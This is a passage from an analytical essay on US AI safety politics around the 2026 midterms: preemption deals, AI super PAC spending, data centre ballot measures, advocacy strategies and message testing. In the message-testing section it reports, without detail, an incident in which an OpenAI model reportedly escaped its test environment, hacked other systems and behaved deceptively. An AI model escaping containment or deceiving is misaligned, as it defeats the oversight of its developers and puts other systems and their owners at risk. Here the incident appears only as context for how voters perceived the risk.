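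Advocates could more easily stay united against preemption of state AI laws when it offered them nothing in return. The 2026 proposals do offer something. The September Senate draft, for example, would give the federal government power to block dangerous models. Someone worried mainly about extinction might accept that trade, while someone who relies on a state's discrimination law would lose by it. Other proposals include Senator Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act and a plan from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A split among advocates could matter more in the next debate over preemption than it did in 2025.

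### Campaign money

Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million in support of AI in 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 cycle. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports this figure, which comes from a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has given millions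 more to a related nonprofit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so neither has treated AI as a party issue.

The biggest fight took place inside one party. In June's Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the result doesn't show that voters punished him for the act, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The race does show that sponsoring a safety law can attract millions in hostile spending, which may be enough to worry other legislators.

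Both networks became more cautious after that. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. The table shows some of the races where they took part.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) from groups favouring light rules or data centres | Graham lost |
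| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

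In Florida, the network that wants stricter AI rules backed the Republican and the one that wants lighter rules backed the Democrat, the reverse of what people would expect from the candidates' parties alone.

The election results are weak evidence of whether the AI networks' spending works. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost along with the rest of their party. Public First could claim a victory in Colorado, which White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, credits to the "AI safety" side of the industry's money. But the same network had spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a Republican who later lost.

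Campaign spending could help align each party with one side of the AI debate. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reports that pro-AI groups spent $18.5 million supporting Republicans and $11 million supporting Democrats. Groups sceptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Politicians who owe their seats to one side's money, or who survived the other side's attacks, have a reason to take that into account when they vote on AI policy.

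### Data centres at the ballot box

Voters decided 41 local measures on data centres on election day, and the side opposing development won 40. They approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. The votes did not cover the whole country, as Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told a Newsweek webinar that Democrats and Republicans differed little in the places that passed restrictions.

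Candidates were much more divided than voters. Newsweek scores every member of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) on several AI questions. Rouhandeh reports that most of the scores do not follow party lines, but that on data centres Republicans average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. This fits well with Fiorina's theory that politicians sort by party before their voters do.

The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia took hard-line positions on data centres in their campaigns, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium on new data centres until the legislature could restrict them, and the new senator, James Talarico, wants to end their sales tax exemption (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026). Sherrod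 Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called his opponent "the face of data centers". In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat the general election candidate on whom the AI industry had spent the most, after nicknaming her "Data Center Darline".

It is unclear how many votes this moved. In the CBS exit polls, most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and voted Republican anyway. An exit poll commissioned by Climate Power, which campaigns for climate policy, put Democrats 21 points ahead on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The group has an interest in persuading Democrats that opposing data centres wins elections. Even if the poll is accurate, voters can trust a party more on an issue without switching their votes because of it.

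The midterms created both an opportunity and a risk for safety measures. Many new members have promised to stand up to AI companies, but few have promised pre-release testing. If opposing data centres becomes a Democratic cause, Republicans who support testing may find that any restriction on AI looks like a Democratic policy. Energy and climate policy became partisan in a similar way in the 1990s.

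### Washington at the end of 2026

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and set its agenda. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, expects technology executives to receive a very large number of subpoenas (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Hearings need only a majority, so they are likely to come before laws.

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

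Trump has changed his position on AI several times, so Republicans now get conflicting cues even from him. On September 14 he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

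Some members of both parties hold positions between those of Sanders and Trump and want testing rules. They include Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal and the three people who wrote the draft SAFE AI Act. They could assemble 60 votes in the Senate, but a bill would also need Trump's signature, or the votes of 67 senators and two-thirds of the House to override his veto. Trump wants to end separate state laws, so the most likely bargain would combine federal testing with preemption of state laws. That bargain is also the one most likely to divide supporters of regulation.

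### Places where party matters less

If polarization were the main obstacle to safety rules, places with less of it should have stronger rules. The European Union seems to fit this pattern. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the large centre-left and centre-right groups both supported it. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, or face fines.

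The resistance came from the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which argued in November 2023 that developers of such models should regulate themselves, partly to protect young European companies such as France's Mistral. The split followed industry and region, as in California, and developers ended up with lighter duties than the Parliament had wanted. Despite broad agreement on the law, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay its rules for high-risk uses of AI, after companies complained that the rules were hard to comply with.

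Britain's lack of binding AI rules is harder to attribute to party division. A Conservative government hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and founded a public institute to test advanced models. The Labour government that followed kept the institute. Labour had promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill.

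In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at a British think tank, describes how safety slipped down the agenda of the summits Britain had started, until the 2025 meeting in Paris became an "AI Action Summit". Whittlestone suggests changes of government, other priorities and international competition as possible reasons. None of these requires a divided public. The EU was further along with legislation because the Commission had proposed its law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its institutions were already committed to finishing it. In Britain, the Labour majority elected in 2024 could have passed a safety law without any opposition votes.

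## The dispute over how advocates should respond

Industry opposition has weakened more American AI safety laws than party division has, but a firm party split could block federal laws for years. People who want safety measures disagree about how to prepare for that. Some want to work to keep the issue bipartisan. Others want to pass modest laws before most voters take an interest, or to unite left and right against AI companies. Others think that the comparison with climate politics is misleading and that the industry is the real obstacle. Nearly all of them focus on American politics, although one large message test took place in Britain.

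### Keeping safety bipartisan

Jeffrey Heninger, who traced the partisan split over the environment for AI Impacts, compares AI safety with the climate movement of the 1980s, when most of the public had not made up its mind. He mainly advises advocates to form alliances in both parties, including with congressional staff and think-tank analysts. He thinks environmentalists erred by allying with Al Gore without also courting rising Republicans, and by giving up on Republicans too early. In 1995, after the fight over Clinton's energy tax, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism, so others might still have listened.

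Heninger also warns against flawed proposals. The energy tax exempted favoured industries, and the Kyoto treaty had terms the Senate had already rejected, so both were easy to attack. He wants movements to stay out of other causes, because more people agree with environmentalists about the environment than about both the environment and abortion. Some AI safety advocates follow this advice strictly and urge colleagues not to post about immigration or housing.

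AI differs from climate change in ways that both help and hurt this strategy. The AI industry gives money to both parties, so neither has an obvious reason to oppose it. But an AI law can affect jobs, children and competition with China, so a politician who supports one will find it hard not to link it to a partisan cause. Some advocates think the movement has already broken Heninger's main rule by relying on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. An executive order has no cosponsors from the other party, and Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office.

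The most serious objection is that advocates do not control whether an issue becomes partisan. Companies or politicians who gain from a split can create one, and climate campaigners' message about protecting everyone's children did not prevent it. Supporters of the strategy reply that a universal message was never enough, and that each party needs its own champions and its own reasons to care. They can point to countries where climate change never divided the parties. But *How new issues become polarized* finds signs that opportunities for bipartisan work on AI have become rarer since 2022. If Republican voters turned against testing while prominent Republicans were still sponsoring testing bills, that would be strong evidence against relying on champions.

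### Passing modest laws quietly

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argues in *Seductive Salience* that public attention can make AI policy worse. He expects voters to attach existing grievances to AI once it becomes prominent. If unemployment rises for any reason, he predicts, people will blame AI, and the fate of an AI law will depend more on the economy than on the law's merits.

Leicht accepts that some policies need public pressure, such as large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs. He thinks advocates should prepare good proposals for those policies before the pressure arrives. He argues that rules for the most advanced models need more precision, because a clumsy law could do harm, for instance by leading companies to keep their strongest models for internal use. He wants advocates and industry to negotiate these rules outside election campaigns, and to use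 political spending to persuade candidates to talk about other issues. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* predicted a brief window for legislation right after the 2026 midterms, before the presidential primaries bring chaos.

Leicht predicts volatility but still hopes to avoid a party split. Others who favour the quiet strategy expect AI safety to become partisan by 2028 whatever advocates do. They hope to use "Secret Congress", a nickname for bipartisan lawmaking on subjects with little news coverage.

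Critics object that this keeps the public out of a decision that affects everyone. Leicht takes the objection seriously but answers that elected representatives may work out a solution during their terms and let voters judge the result. This answer is weaker for a deal that overrides state laws, because repealing it would require 60 votes in the Senate, even if voters disliked it.

A more practical objection is that companies have little reason to compromise in private. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions decide it, which currently favours the technology lobby. Leicht replies that the prospect of public anger gives companies a reason to compromise, since refusing modest rules now risks much harsher ones later. He also rejects the comparison with campaigns against tobacco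 companies, because supporters of AI regulation have money and access to policymakers.

New York's RAISE Act supports the objection, because the governor weakened the version legislators had passed. California's SB 53 supports Leicht's reply, but companies accepted that narrow law only after a very public fight over a broader one. The quiet strategy would look mistaken if Congress passed no safety law before the 2028 primaries even though AI drove few votes in 2026. The assumption that prominence brings partisanship is also doubtful. Local data centres became a prominent issue in 2026, and opposition grew by similar amounts among Republican and Democratic voters, though candidates did divide.

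### Uniting left and right against AI companies

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in the newsletter Transformer, argues for a mass movement. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, tells Transformer that safety advocates cannot match the industry's money unless they ally with people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. McCoy thinks these worries share one cause, the unaccountable power of AI investors and executives. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains existential risk to the public, says campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach their destination.

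A coalition of this kind already has a platform, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute organized. More than 900 people and 313 organizations have signed it, including Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations. The declaration calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, and for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. A technology institute run by the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, endorsed the declaration's spirit but added its own demands, including stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection.

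In September, Bernie Sanders and Bannon spoke at the same event in Washington. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American technology. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) added that Sanders wanted Congress to act and Bannon preferred action by Trump. Both men attacked the industry's power, but a treaty and a technology cutoff would be hard to combine in one law.

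Leicht predicted this kind of trouble in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He argues that a popular movement needs simple and stable demands, whereas useful safety rules change as the technology does. Causes with broader appeal, such as opposition to big technology companies, would then take over the movement. He also worries that politicians would dismiss genuine public concern as the work of paid organizers, and that experts would lose credibility by association with the movement's most extreme members. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had reportedly posted in the online chat of the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack.

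McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that organize will shape the laws. Transformer adds that organized politics gives angry people an alternative to violence. *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), published by the Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site, accuses Sanders and union leaders of allying with "the fascist right". This opposition matters less than whether unions and religious conservatives stay in the movement.

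Left and right cooperated well when they only had to block the federal ban on state AI laws. A better test is whether they can agree on a bill. If the coalition wins only restrictions on data centres and children's chatbots over the next few years, Leicht will have been right about where such a movement leads.

### Treating the industry as the main obstacle

Some people who discuss AI policy online think the climate comparison misleads advocates. They point out that climate change is a bipartisan issue in most countries, and that cheaper clean energy has brought progress even where it is partisan. In their view, advocates are drawing lessons for an international problem from one country's party politics.

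The comparison with climate change is more useful than its critics allow, because many of the leading AI companies are American and depend on American law. Cheap solar panels also helped countries cut emissions without political agreement, but nobody knows whether making advanced AI safe will be cheap.

A stronger argument concerns industry influence. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on policy. It also reports that in Britain, AI companies and their allies had more than 530 meetings at ministerial level and outnumbered all other voices by 8.7 to one. The founder concludes that money usually wins when the public is not watching, so advocates should make AI an election issue. Leicht recommends against doing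 so for advanced AI.

Public pressure can fail when the parties are divided, as it has on gun control, where years of pressure have produced little federal legislation. The founder replies that AI raises questions of economic inequality that cross party lines. This is not very convincing, because inequality has not united the parties on taxes. The founder also warns that AI safety could become one party's cause, as climate policy did, and so partly accepts a comparison that others reject.

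So far, the legislative record in California, New York and the European Union fits the view that industry is a larger obstacle to safety policy than polarization. The record cannot show whether this will continue, because the parties have not yet taken opposite sides. If one party voted down a safety bill that the main developers had accepted, that would be good evidence that polarization had become the larger obstacle.

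### Which messages move people

A mass movement needs messages that make people act, and extinction has done poorly in two of the main tests. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. They asked which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages at random and asked for the most and the least compelling. A simple way to score a message is:

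score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

If people saw a message 100 times, chose it as the best 40 times and as the worst 15 times, it would score (40 − 15) ÷ 100 = 0.25. Every question produces one best and one worst choice, so the scores must balance around zero. Some messages have to score below zero even if people find all 18 persuasive.

Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and weapons of mass destruction third. Inequality and mental health ranked lower, and existential risk came last overall. It was last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond better to dangers they can relate to their own lives, but they have not tested these explanations on AI. The jobs theme also had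 a weakness, because people in their focus groups cared about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely connected the risk to politics.

According to the same founder's essay, the British group Social Change Lab ran a larger, preregistered trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026. Participants read about one kind of harm, and researchers then measured their willingness to act.

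| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Country and date | United States, October 2025 | Britain, March 2026 |
| Best-performing theme | Jobs | Environmental harm (100) |
| Other results | Children second | Jobs 58, relationships 38 |
| Worst-performing theme | Existential risk | Human extinction (14) |

The British scores are relative to the best theme, which is set at 100, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. The jobs theme may have won the American test partly because that test had no environmental theme. More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of mobilization than choosing between messages.

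Both earlier tests took place before a security incident that made loss of control easier to imagine. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in July, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. In August the script instead described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Both groups found catastrophic risks plausible after hearing this script. Most participants had not heard of the incident.

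The researchers changed other parts of the script too, and participants heard about jobs, children and data centres before they heard about catastrophe. A focus group also cannot show how many voters would react the same way. The result still suggests that extinction messages have been weak partly because they were hypothetical. *Effective AI Outreach* reports similar evidence from an earlier pilot, in which 79% of participants said they had become more concerned after about three minutes of reading about catastrophic risks. People often report such changes when a researcher has just asked them to read something alarming, so the figure probably overstates the effect.

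### Whether the best message is also the least divisive

The message that moves the most people may divide the parties. The message about environmental harm did best in the British test, and the one about jobs did best in the American test. In the summer Annenberg survey, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to expect both kinds of harm. The inequality message did best among Americans aged 25 to 34, and the message about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

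The parties are much less divided over keeping AI under human control, as AP-NORC found, but the issue has been poor at getting people to act. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 73% of likely voters wanted children protected from manipulative AI and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The superintelligence measure has nearly as much support, but few people put it first when they have to choose what to act on.

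Children's safety comes closest to doing both jobs. It did well in the 2025 test whatever the wording, and candidates of both parties gained from supporting company liability for harm to children in the Institute for Family Studies experiment. But the resulting laws may do nothing about advanced AI. As Leicht points out in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, a politician worried about chatbots and children can pass a rule on chatbots and stop there. Though Trippenbach and colleagues accept that campaigns could stall at age limits, they hope that testing, audits and liability rules written for chatbots could later cover catastrophic risks too. Britain's Online Safety Act is an encouraging case. It followed a campaign by the father of Molly Russell, a teenager whose death a coroner linked partly to online content, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots.

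Advocates also disagree about whether to portray companies as villains. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm and toward explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. Engagious found that specific proposals could win over conservatives, who distrusted "more regulation" but supported rules such as government testing and a way to shut down AI in a crisis. Liberals also supported these rules, though some doubted the government would enforce them competently.

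### Measures that both camps can support

Safety and ethics advocates could cooperate on particular rules without agreeing on which danger matters most. Arnold and Toner start with government expertise, because a regulator needs skilled staff whether it is investigating a biased hiring tool or a model that can help build weapons. They recommend higher salaries, faster hiring and more money for the science of measuring AI systems, since companies can now pick the test results that make them look best. Federal agencies could limit their purchases to AI systems that independent auditors have certified, and a public board could supervise the auditors, as one already does for accounting firms.

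Arnold and Toner propose a government incident-reporting system with powers to investigate, like those in aviation. This is one of the most promising joint measures because California and New York have already passed versions of it and participants in the Engagious groups supported it. But the two camps might want different incidents reported. The FRONTIER Act, for example, counts only risks of mass casualties or enormous property damage as catastrophic. A reporting rule with that threshold would not cover a welfare system that wrongly cut off thousands of people, and ethics advocates would have little reason to campaign for a rule that left out such harms.

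*We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, calls for the camps to go further and unite against the power of the AI companies, whichever harms they fear. Some safety advocates would rather keep a neutral distance from the ethics camp, because Republicans associate its concerns with the left. A joint agenda could bring the two camps closer while widening the divide between the parties. Public expertise and incident reporting carry less of that risk than a general alliance, since each camp can argue for them separately, and a Republican sponsor can defend them on national security grounds without endorsing either camp's wider politics.
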